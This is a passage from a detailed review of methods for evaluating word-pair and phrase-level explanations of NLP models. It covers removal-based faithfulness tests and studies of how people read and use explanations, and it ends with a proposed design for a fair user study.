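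The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model's score for "negative" rises by 0.6 if a review contains "dull" or "tedious" (or both) and by 0.4 if it contains "overlong". In a review with all three words, deleting "dull" leaves the score unchanged, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only "dull" reduces the total rise from 1 to 0.6, so its sufficiency is 0.4. For "overlong", comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.6. Because lower sufficiency is better, an explanation that picks "overlong" does better on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency than one that picks "dull".

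*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the actual change, so it is closely related to surrogate fit.

### Removing tuples instead of words

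One way to run a removal test on tuples is to remove every word in the highest-ranked ones. But the top item is one word in a single-score explanation, two in a list of pairs and perhaps seven in a list of phrase pairs, and removing seven words usually changes the output more than removing one. A fair test therefore has to remove the same number of distinct words for every explanation, taking as many items from each list as that requires.

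Treating tuples as plain sets of words also means that comprehensiveness and sufficiency test whether the tuples contain the right words, but not whether those words interact. For the invented model of "not bad", the pair has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. It has the same scores for the additive model with the same Shapley values, in which the words don't interact.

Kang and colleagues use a version that does use the tuple scores. They remove the $r$ words whose removal the surrogate predicts will change the output most. In the review above, the Shapley values are 0.3 for "dull", 0.3 for "tedious" and 0.4 for "overlong". With $r=2$, these scores select "overlong" and one of the other words, and removing them lowers the output by 0.4. A surrogate with a score of −0.6 for the pair "dull, tedious" accounts for the duplication and selects those two words, and removing them lowers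 the output by 0.6.

### Words, word pairs and span pairs compared

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares three types of explanation under the same conditions. They score single words, pairs of words, and pairs of spans (runs of neighbouring words), respectively. The comparison uses two tasks in which the model reads two texts: natural language inference, with the SNLI dataset, and checking claims against evidence, with FEVER. The models are BERT and BART, both small transformers by 2026 standards.

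Each type of explanation came in three versions. The single-word scores were Shapley values, attention weights or integrated gradients. Each word pair joined a word from one text to a word from the other. Sun and colleagues scored a pair by averaging its two directional Shapley scores, taking the attention between its words, or applying integrated gradients to the attention links. They then used the Louvain algorithm to group the words into span pairs, and scored each span pair by averaging the scores of the word pairs inside it.

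None of these pair scores subtracts the words' separate effects, so the comparison doesn't test interaction indices such as Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap.

For the removal tests, Sun and colleagues counted the distinct words in the top three span pairs and allowed the other explanations the same number. They replaced the removed words with a mask token and recorded whether the predicted label changed, instead of how far its probability fell. Three other measures completed the comparison:

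- Agreement with human annotation measures how highly an explanation ranks the words, or the pairs, that people had marked as important.
- Simulatability measures how much the explanations help a second model predict the first model's answers.
- Complexity is the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few items have most of the importance.

Two datasets, two models and three base methods give 12 comparisons. The first two rows of the table count how often each type did best, and the other rows average the published results over all 12. The figures in brackets are for randomly chosen words or pairs or, in the last row, for random scores.

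| Measure | Single words | Word pairs | Span pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comprehensiveness | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Best sufficiency | 3 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Agreement on words (out of 100) | 64.9 (68.4) | 73.4 (71.1) | 73.5 (71.0) |
| Agreement on pairs (out of 100) | – | 21.3 (14.0) | 32.0 (24.5) |
| Gain in simulation (F1 points) | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 2.33 | 2.63 | 2.23 (2.67) |

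Sun and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, since span pairs agreed better with human annotation than single words did but never had the best comprehensiveness. Their comprehensiveness was probably limited because spans include words that don't contribute to the prediction. When only ten words can be removed per explanation, each "the" inside a span takes the place of a word that might have mattered. Span pairs and single words both beat random choices on comprehensiveness in every case, but word pairs based on integrated gradients mostly did worse than random.

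The sufficiency result is hard to rely on. The paper's formula gives an explanation a score of 1 when the label stays the same, so higher is better, but according to the captions in its appendix, lower is better. Sun and colleagues attribute the success of span pairs to their coherence. If that is right, part of the advantage may come from leaving the model with more natural text. On FEVER, which has longer texts, neither kind of pair clearly beat random choices.

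The random baselines also weaken the result on human agreement. In the comparison of pairs, span pairs beat word pairs by 10.7 points, but random span pairs beat random word pairs by 10.5, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the format. In the comparison of words, span pairs exceed their random baseline by only 2.5 points, and single words fall below theirs.

The simulation result is somewhat stronger. The second model had the same architecture as the first and read the text with the important words marked. Span pairs helped most in 10 of the 12 comparisons according to the paper's tables, although its text gives 9. When Sun and colleagues appended the explanation to the text instead of marking words inside it, span pairs helped most in 8. This test had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right spans. The low entropy of span pairs is weak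 evidence that they are easy to read, because a span pair counts as one item however many words it contains.

Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates why one might want pairs despite these results. In a fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. A pair can show that the model matched the two occurrences, which separate scores for each can't do. But the removal tests don't measure whether an explanation shows the match.

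### Models whose rules are known

A more direct test is to train a model on a task that requires particular interactions, then check which methods find them. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, did this with two artificial languages. A string is valid in the identity language if its first two symbols match, regardless of the rest, and in the bracket language if its round and square brackets are correctly nested. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to tell valid strings from slightly corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes, and they report similar results for transformers.

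To make no mistakes, a network must compare the first two symbols in the identity language and match each bracket with its partner in the bracket language. Jumelet and Zuidema measured how highly each method ranked these pairs. A score of 1 means that the correct pair always ranked first, and random rankings score about 0.5. The results depended heavily on what replaced the removed symbols.

| Method | Identity: zeros | Identity: valid strings | Identity: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other type | Brackets: fitted to context |
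|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |

With zeros as filler, no method in the table ranked the correct pairs perfectly. The best filler for the bracket language replaces a round bracket with a square one and vice versa. To see why this works for an interaction index, suppose the network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. Swapping one bracket makes the string invalid, but swapping its partner as well makes it valid again. With all other brackets in place, the joint effect of two partners is $1-0-0+1=2$, compared with $1-0-0+0=1$ for any other two brackets. This filler also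 never shows the network an unfamiliar symbol. However, it requires knowing the rule in advance and has no obvious equivalent for English. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining brackets works almost as well and needs only the training data.

The two Shapley indices were the most dependable. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians were each perfect on the identity language with one of the fillers, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that these methods consistently fail is too strong. But each needed a different filler, so someone who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which filler to use.

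Jumelet and Zuidema then used RoBERTa to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on grammatically, such as an adjective with its noun. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.75 with zeros as filler and Shapley-Taylor 0.74, both well above chance. Integrated Hessians scored 0.58. Zeros were among the best fillers for this task, although they had been poor for the brackets.

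The English results are harder to interpret because nobody knows whether RoBERTa judges sentences by these grammatical links. A low score could mean that the method missed an interaction or that the model didn't have it. Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem" for the difficulty of applying conclusions from small artificial tasks to real language models.

### When the kind of evidence changes

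Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, tested whether the choice of known answers changes which explanation method looks best. The experiments used three language models with seven billion parameters each and two single-score gradient methods. In sentences such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", only "a niece" determines whether the verb is "hasn't" or "haven't", so an explanation of the verb form should rank those words first.

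This sentence comes from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical but often strange sentences. Serrano suspected that their strangeness might distort the results, so also had each model generate sentences with the same structure. These were far more predictable to the models, with perplexity falling from 176 to 26 for Llama 2 and from 946 to 43 for Mistral. To test knowledge instead of grammar, Serrano collected generated sentences that correctly name a book and its main character, where the title is the evidence for the character's name.

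The table shows how much of the preceding text a reader has to go through, in order of score, to reach a piece of evidence. Lower is better, and the figures in brackets are for a random order. Each token's score is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient.

| Model | BLiMP grammar | Model-written grammar | Book characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.35 (0.53) | 0.34 (0.44) | 0.34 (0.21) |
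| Mistral | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.21 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.15) |
| OLMo | 0.50 (0.54) | 0.52 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.24) |

Using more natural sentences didn't change the recommendation. For Llama 2 and Mistral, this method beat a random order on both grammar tests, and for OLMo it was of little use on either. But on the book sentences, it did worse than random for all three models. The other method, which multiplies gradients by embeddings, was no better than random on these sentences for Llama 2 and Mistral. Serrano checked whether the book sentences' greater length was responsible, but the recommendation still differed with only the shorter half.

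The tests also differed in what the scores explained. For grammar, they explained the model's preference for one verb form over the other, while for books they explained the character's name without comparing it to an alternative. This may account for some of the difference in results. The experiment tested no tuple methods, but it is still a reason for caution about them. A method that recovers matching brackets, or the link between a subject and its verb, may not recover the interactions behind a factual answer.

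### Do more terms always fit better?

Adding terms to an explanation never worsens its fit to the masked texts used to compute it, even if the extra terms are meaningless. If the outputs for 500 masked texts were pure noise, a regression with 20 word scores would still reproduce about 4 per cent of their variation. Adding scores for all 190 pairs of those words would raise this to about 42 per cent.

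Measuring the fit on new masked texts removes this advantage, because scores fitted to noise don't predict new noise. Kang and colleagues measured the fit of SPEX's surrogates this way. Even on new masked texts, a better fit may not justify a longer explanation, so one should also compare explanations of equal length.

Explanations with interactions can be more faithful even when they use no more terms than single-word explanations. For "not bad", two Fourier terms, one for "not" and one for the pair, reproduce every output, which the two single-word terms can't do. In a test on film reviews, SPEX fitted the longest reviews better than single-word scores did, using fewer terms than there were words.

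Counting distinct words is another way to measure an explanation's size. Ten words can form 45 pairs, so two explanations may involve the same words but differ greatly in length. Sun and colleagues kept the number of distinct words equal, which is appropriate for a removal test but doesn't make the explanations equally long.

Unequal explanation sizes can make comparisons misleading even when every explanation gives one score per word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a sufficiency test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. The test keeps more words for a method that gives generally higher scores, and the method can look better for that reason alone. On film reviews with Llama 3.1, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 to 21 with four common gradient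 methods. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132 and the gradient methods at most 0.089, where higher is better in this version of the test.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. But several established methods still scored below random on average comprehensiveness. In their plots for Llama on short film reviews, the methods beat random only when the expected share was at least half. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether this is because the model needs the surrounding context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

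### Masked text is unlike normal text

Bastings and Filippova warn that deleting words may change the output because the input becomes strange, a problem that applies to both removal tests and interaction scores. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered inputs should resemble the ones a model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, ordinary perturbation methods fail no matter how well their scores predict the outputs.

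The objection is especially serious for tuples. Scoring one word by removal requires only texts with a single word missing, but the Möbius coefficient of a pair depends on texts with all but one or two words missing. Serrano's grammar experiments are only limited reassurance, because BLiMP's sentences are strange but have no words missing.

One response is to give more weight to texts that keep most of their words. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) does this for models that match images to captions. It keeps each word or image patch with probability $p$ and fits scores to the model's outputs under that weighting. A twenty-word text keeps ten words on average with $p=0.5$ and eighteen with $p=0.9$.

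Changing $p$ also changes which interactions stand out. If a model responds only to a complete phrase of ten words, the pair score rises from 0.004 at $p=0.5$ to 0.43 at $p=0.9$. If any one of three insults is enough for a negative verdict, the pair score is $-(1-p)$, which shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1 over the same range. Removing fewer words keeps the texts more natural and makes the phrase easier to detect, but it makes the duplication among the insults harder to detect because another insult is usually still there.

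For models that write text, there is another complication. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tests explanations of generated biographies by removing the source sentences they select. The effect was limited for every method, because the model could write something plausible from memory. A small change therefore doesn't prove that an explanation chose the wrong sentences. (This paper also reverses the usual signs, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.)

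### Different indices and different tests

Two interaction indices can give different tuples for the same model and both be accurate about what they measure, because they weight contexts differently. In Jumelet and Zuidema's tests, the choice of index mattered less than the choice of filler. On the bracket language, the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices never differed by more than 0.08 with the same filler, while changing the filler moved the Shapley interaction index from 0.56 to 1. These figures concern only the ranking of pairs by two closely related indices, so they don't show that the scores themselves agree.

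One can also compare indices by how well they predict the same new outputs, but the comparison requires checking how each paper calculates the fit. Thies and colleagues report an $R^2$ that divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs, whereas Kang and colleagues first subtract the average output. For the Shapley values of "not bad", the two formulas give −0.33 and −0.6. Checking that the scores sum to the output can't replace measuring the fit, because methods designed to have that property pass automatically, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

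Interactions inside a model also limit how well any explanation can score on a removal test. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025) compare two invented models that each take four words, split into two pairs. The first model adds 0.7 to its output if either word in one pair is present, and 0.3 if either word in the other pair is. The second adds the same amounts only if both words in a pair are present. They remove the words one by one and average the change from the original output over the four steps to get a comprehensiveness score. The best ranking of the words scores 0.6 on the first model and 0.925 on the second. Even the worst ranking scores 0.65 on the second model, more than the best ranking scores on the first.

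Edin and colleagues found the same problem in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score was typically about 0.8 for one version of BERT but only about 0.3 for one version of RoBERTa. They therefore rescaled each result between the lowest and highest possible scores. Rescaling often changed which model's explanations looked most faithful, but rarely changed the order of methods within a model. The problem therefore probably doesn't affect comparisons like Sun and colleagues', which rank explanations of the same model.

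Some tests can't be passed by any explanation that gives each word a single score. Edin and colleagues describe one that requires the scores of any group of words to add up to the effect of removing that group. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two words is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing just one changes nothing, so each word must score 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the two scores must also add up to 1. A separate score of 1 for removing the pair would resolve the contradiction.

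Shanklin and colleagues don't expect one measure of faithfulness to replace all the others. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims, which changes to the input are relevant and how to combine the results, and that these choices need reasons from the setting. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. They examined one bank's procedure for selecting these reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the choices in that procedure but left others open. If an explanation claims only that a pair of words mattered, removing the pair may be enough to test it, but if it claims that the words worked together, one also has to remove each word separately and compare the outputs.

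## Can people understand and use them?

People can misread an explanation and still find it convincing, and those who read it correctly may still be unable to predict what the model will do. For example, the single scores for the invented model of "not bad" are 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The correct reading is that "not" counts in the film's favour and "bad" counts for nothing. But someone who reads the scores this way will expect the model's output to stay positive if "bad" is deleted, and it actually falls from +1 to −1.

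*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as deciding whether to accept a model's answer. A third question, between these two, is whether people read the explanation correctly. Studies with people often measure one of these three things and draw conclusions about another.

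### Agreement with human annotation

Many papers compare explanations with annotations, in which people mark the words or phrases that justify an answer. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* provides a dataset of annotated phrase pairs called SpanEx. Its examples are pairs of texts, and three professional annotators linked phrases in one text to phrases in the other and labelled each relation. For example, "French dinner" is paired with the broader term "dinner".

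The annotators saw the correct answer first and had to choose pairs that fit it. An example labelled as a contradiction needed at least one pair of opposites, and annotations that broke such rules went back for correction. SpanEx therefore records why an answer is right, which may not be why a model gave it. If a model reaches the right answer through a shortcut, such as reacting to the word "not" wherever it appears, a faithful explanation will differ from the annotations. If the model is wrong, the annotations don't cover its answer. Agreement with them is evidence only that an explanation looks reasonable.

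People also disagree about which pairs matter. Of the longer phrase pairs that anyone marked in the natural language inference texts, only about a quarter matched exactly across all three annotators. If the phrases only have to overlap by a word on each side, the share is 65 per cent for longer phrases and 20 per cent for shorter ones. The paper's high agreement scores, 0.69 to 0.92 where 1 is perfect, measure agreement on the type of relation, and only for pairs that all three people had marked. An explanation that misses an annotated pair may therefore still give another good reason.

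Tsang and colleagues evaluated Archipelago, their method for merging interacting words into groups, by comparing its phrase scores with sentiment labels that people had given the same phrases on a five-point scale. For the highest and lowest tenth of scores, the correlation was 0.836. It was 0.737 for integrated gradients summed over each phrase, 0.286 for the Shapley-Taylor index and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index.

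The interaction indices do badly on this test, but they measure something else. People label the whole phrase, and "bad, awful" is negative even though its interaction score is positive, so an interaction index could be perfectly accurate and still do badly. The paper's other correlation, 0.809 for single words, compares the scores with the weights of a linear classifier, not with people's labels.

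Nor does agreement imply faithfulness. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, phrase pairs matched human annotation well but never had the best comprehensiveness.

### How people read a heatmap

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people interpret heatmaps as intended (*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 2022). They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences each, with the words in different strengths of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so they were unrelated to the words' length or meaning. The researchers used a statistical model of the 7,442 usable ratings to separate the effect of colour from the effects of the word, the sentence and the individual rater.

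Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people broadly understood the display. Ratings also rose with word length, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured area, but fell beyond about eight letters. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings, and words in long sentences got lower ones. Some people relied on their own judgement instead of the display. One gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter.

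The test statistic was 729 for colour and 4.2 for word length. It measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how many points it adds to a rating. Schuff and colleagues plot the effect sizes as curves, and colour spans a much wider range than anything else, so the biases are real but don't outweigh the scores.

Two further studies tested whether the effects recur. In one, 25 German speakers rated sentences that a fact-checking model had supposedly assessed. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews coloured by integrated gradients instead of random numbers. Word length distorted the ratings in both. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study, so the evidence for that bias is weak. Capital letters also raised ratings in that study, by 1.91 on the statistical model's underlying scale for a word entirely in capitals (standard error 0.96)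 and by 0.41 for a word with one initial capital.

The study with 60 people also compared displays. Replacing the colours with a bar chart removed the effect of word length, since every bar had the same width. Ratings were lower overall, and people still judged words relative to the others in the sentence. Another display adjusted the colours to cancel the biases found in the first study. This stopped the ratings from drifting over the session but replaced the word-length bias with a different one.

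A word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, but a strongly coloured neighbour from outside the phrase made a word seem less important.

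With SHAP values, the effects within a phrase came from the word on the right instead. The estimates for a left neighbour in the same phrase ranged from about 4.5 to 5.5 on the underlying scale. Two of the three significant results with random colours only just passed the usual threshold, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.049. I think the general finding is safer to trust than the details.

The result means that readers combine neighbouring scores whether or not the model combined the words. Someone who sees "New" and "York" both in red may infer that the model responded to the city, when it may have responded to each word separately. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing scores word by word. A single score for the tuple "New York" might remove the ambiguity, but they didn't test this.

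### A placebo for explanations

Even a score that people read correctly is useful only if it helps them do something. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested this with 796 crowdworkers and models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, a participant saw bar charts explaining two models and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and both were tested on New York listings. Some participants saw placebo charts, which showed random importance scores in the same style.

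The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The models in the second column used eight extra features, most of them categories.

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

Participants were right 69.5 per cent of the time with SHAP and 60.2 per cent with the placebo's random scores, so the content of the SHAP explanation accounts for only about 9 points of its almost 20-point advantage over guessing. The ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than the placebo. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who had no useful information picked the model with the lower displayed error, against the instructions. That strategy gives the right answer in five of ten trials with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which is close to the placebo results.

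The charts showed between one and 19 features, and the number had no detectable effect on people's choices. This doesn't show that long lists of word pairs would be harmless, because the experiment used no text and each bar stood for a familiar feature, such as the number of bedrooms. But the placebo would work equally well for tuples.

### Sentences, phrases and chosen groups

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences. They used SHAP scores for BERT and highlighted about 10 per cent of each text in both cases. Participants decided whether a film review was positive, or whether a Wikipedia article had a promotional tone. A control group saw no highlights.

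| Highlighting | Accuracy, reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Time, Wikipedia (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 2,292 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 3,134 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,047 |

People did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks, but on the reviews they did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues call the advantage of sentences significant, but their tests of accuracy don't support this. After correcting for several comparisons, they needed a p-value below 0.017, and they got 0.03 for the reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia.

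The participants were also predicting the correct label, not the model's output. Zafar and colleagues argue that the two tasks are almost equivalent because the classifiers were nearly always right. But this also weakens the test, because someone can do well by reading the review without learning anything about the classifier.

They give stability as a separate reason to prefer sentences. When two copies of BERT were trained from different starting weights, their top quarter of sentences was identical in 53 per cent of reviews, but their top quarter of words never was. The difference is partly arithmetic, because a review with eight sentences has only two to match in its top quarter, while a review with 200 words has 50.

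Chen and colleagues tested phrase trees by asking nine crowdworkers to predict a model's output. The workers saw film reviews together with the highest-scoring word or phrase from each explanation method, up to five words long. They guessed whether the model had answered "positive" or "negative", or said that they couldn't tell. On 100 reviews classified by an LSTM, the guesses matched the model's answers 89 per cent of the time with phrases from HEDGE (the phrase-tree method), 85 per cent with LIME's top words and 56 per cent with a common estimate of Shapley values.

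HEDGE's lead over LIME was four reviews in a hundred, and HEDGE could show a phrase where LIME showed a word. A more serious problem is that the participants could read the review. The LSTM was right 87 per cent of the time, so a careful reader who ignored the explanation would have matched its predictions almost as often as people did with HEDGE. BERT was right 97 per cent of the time, but people using HEDGE's phrases matched its predictions only 75 per cent of the time. Some of that gap may come from people saying they couldn't tell, but the figures probably reflect how strongly a phrase sounds positive or negative by itself more than how well people understood the model.

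Boyle and colleagues' tool, CafGa, lets users select stretches of text as units and estimates a Shapley value for each one. In one example, GPT-4o mini declines to recommend a restaurant to someone who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences only roughly indicate why. When the user separates "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish", both phrases score highly, and a fidelity measure based on adding and removing text rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

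Ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four machine-learning experts then picked the most helpful of three explanations for each task. They chose the human-made one 64 per cent of the time, MExGen's 28 per cent and PartitionSHAP's 8 per cent. These figures measure preference, and the people who made the groups had read the task and knew which facts ought to matter, so their explanations would make sense to another reader. Boyle and colleagues try to limit this bias by showing users how the model's output changes when groups are removed. Novices rated the tool less easy to use than experts did (3.0 against 5.0 out of 7) but slightly more helpful.

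CafGa's groups can't overlap, and each gets one score, so the display doesn't show whether the words inside a group interact. People didn't predict a model's output from scores for pairs or larger tuples in any of these experiments. HEDGE's experiment comes closest, but it tests one phrase at a time on unedited reviews.

### Complete or short

A complete list of tuples quickly becomes too long to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, whatever the format. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities for every input, as precisely as one likes. Leaving out small terms, their result is

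$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \text{perplexity}\bigr]+\text{length of the explanation}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[C(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

The first term is low when the AI predicts the true outputs well. $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the output $Y$ from the input $X$, so its average is high when the task is complex. As in data compression, anyone with a completely faithful explanation could reconstruct the AI's predictions and use them to encode the true output compactly. The explanation and the encoded output together can't be shorter than the shortest program, so the explanation has to be long if the task is complex and the AI is good.

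However, the inequality hardly matters for a sentiment classifier when applied to one review at a time, because one bit is enough to describe the label. It matters for systems that write long texts or generate images. Its standard of completeness is also far stricter than the one tuple explanations are meant to meet, since each covers only one text and its masked versions.

For a single text, how long an explanation must be depends on its format. If any one of ten insults makes a review negative, all 1,023 Möbius coefficients are nonzero, but the sentence "the review is negative if it contains at least one of these words" describes the model exactly. A model that responded irregularly to each masked version of the text would have no short description in any format.

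Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. A list of tuples has to be shortened carefully. The exact explanation of "not bad" has the scores −1, −2 and 4. Keeping only the largest, the 4 for the pair, gives an $R^2$ of −1.8, much worse than guessing the average. Refitting with only that entry gives the pair a score of 2 above a baseline of −1 and raises $R^2$ to 0.6. A display that shows only the top few tuples should therefore use refitted scores and state how well the short version fits.

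The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes CLUE, a method that turns pairs of phrases into sentences explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain. One variant steers the model's attention towards the phrase pairs, and the other mentions them in the prompt. The first produced more faithful explanations, but people rated the second as more helpful. The thesis suggests that isolated phrases may omit context that people consider important.

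Reading a long explanation also leaves less time for the source text. In a user study by Warren and colleagues, included in the thesis, people decided whether to accept a model's verdict on a claim. They saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty or no explanation, and could open two passages of evidence. Most participants (64 per cent) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. People didn't find either kind of explanation significantly more useful than the other. Those who reported relying more on the AI also made more use of explanations, while those who relied on it less made more use of the evidence. These explanations were sentences, not scores, but reading a table of word pairs would also take time away from the source text.

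### Ways to show tuples

Any display of tuples makes some information easy to see and hides the rest. The table shows how "not bad" would look in four formats.

| Display | "Not bad" | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | −1 and −2 on the diagonal, 4 where "not" meets "bad" | The phrase's total effect; interactions among three or more words |
| Links | Both words in the colour for +1, joined by an arrow | The size and sign of the interaction |
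| Tree | +1 for the phrase, with −1 and −2 below it | The interaction score itself; pairs that overlap |
| Sentence | "'Bad' counts against the film, but 'not bad' counts in its favour" | The sizes of the effects |

Of these displays, a matrix shows pairs most completely, but it grows quickly with the length of the text, and most of its values may be close to zero. If it uses colour, people may judge each cell relative to the others, as they did with heatmaps.

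Archipelago's display uses arrows to show interactions and colours to show the total effect of each group. It is easy to scan with only three arrows, but it looks the same whether the words depend on each other or duplicate each other.

A tree shows how an effect changes as words combine. The reader can see that "bad" is negative and "not bad" is positive, but has to work out the interaction from the scores for "not", "bad" and "not bad". A full tree has almost twice as many nodes as the sentence has words, so it gets crowded too.

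Explanations written as sentences are the easiest to read, but they are also the most prone to error. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) asked ten people with a background in computational linguistics to predict BERT's labels for 80 film reviews and 120 news stories. Participants saw a heatmap, an extract of important words, a sentence made from a template or an explanation written by GPT-3.5. All four were based on single-word scores. GPT-3.5's explanations led to the most accurate predictions and received the highest ratings. The template sentences were slightly easier to understand than heatmaps but less helpful.

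GPT-3.5's explanations didn't always match the scores. For one business story, they described "group" and "growth" as important, although these words had some of the lowest scores. GPT-3.5 could also classify the text itself, so its explanations may have helped people predict the label even where they misrepresented BERT. Feldhus and colleagues removed the predicted label and close synonyms from the explanations, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out. People were right about 91 per cent of the time with heatmaps, which left little room for other formats to do better.

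### A fair test

A fair test of tuples would give everyone the same texts and the same model, and ask them to predict the model's output after a text is edited. For example, each participant could work through twenty film reviews. For each one, they would read the review, see how the model classified it and study an explanation with six entries. The explanation would then disappear, and they would predict how the model classifies an edited version of the review.

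One group would see scores for six words. Another would see scores for four words and for two pairs made up of those words. This gives both groups six entries, and the pairs add no new words. Both groups would see bar charts, to avoid the bias towards longer words. A third group would see no explanation, and two placebo groups would see the same charts with the scores shuffled. Each format needs its own placebo because people may respond to the format itself. Half of the edits should change the verdict, so that someone who always answers "no change" is right only half the time.

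Common sense is harder to control for. Nobody needs an explanation to guess that deleting "not" from "not bad" makes a review negative. One solution is to use two models that agree on the original texts but respond differently to edits, and to assign participants to one of them at random. The two invented classifiers with identical single scores illustrate this:

| Text after the edit | Model that reverses "bad" after "not" | Model that treats "not" as praise |
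|---|---|---|
| "not bad" (unedited) | +1 | +1 |
| "not" | −1 | +1 |
| "bad" | −2 | 0 |

Readers need the pair scores, 4 and 0, to predict that deleting "bad" changes the verdict for one model but not the other, because common sense would lead them to the same prediction for both.

The experimenter should also calculate how well a perfect reader would do by adding up the displayed scores of the remaining words. If the perfect reader gets 90 per cent right and people get 65, the explanation contains the information but people have trouble using it. If the perfect reader also gets 65 per cent, improving the display will not help much. This comparison works only if the scores come from the same kind of change as the edits. Scores based on replacing words with a blank token may not predict what happens when a writer deletes them. Participants could also rate how convincing they find each explanation,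 to show whether the ratings are related to accuracy.

Such a test needs more people than most of the studies above had. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent correct, about the size of SHAP's lead over the placebo, requires roughly 350 independent answers per group. Detecting a rise from 80 to 84 per cent, the gap between words and sentences on film reviews, requires about 1,440. Answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, which raises the number of answers needed. If each person gives twenty answers with a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the test needs about 35 people per group to detect the larger rise and 140 to detect the smaller one. The analysis would also have to allow for some reviews being harder than others, since differences between items had a large effect in the Airbnb experiment.
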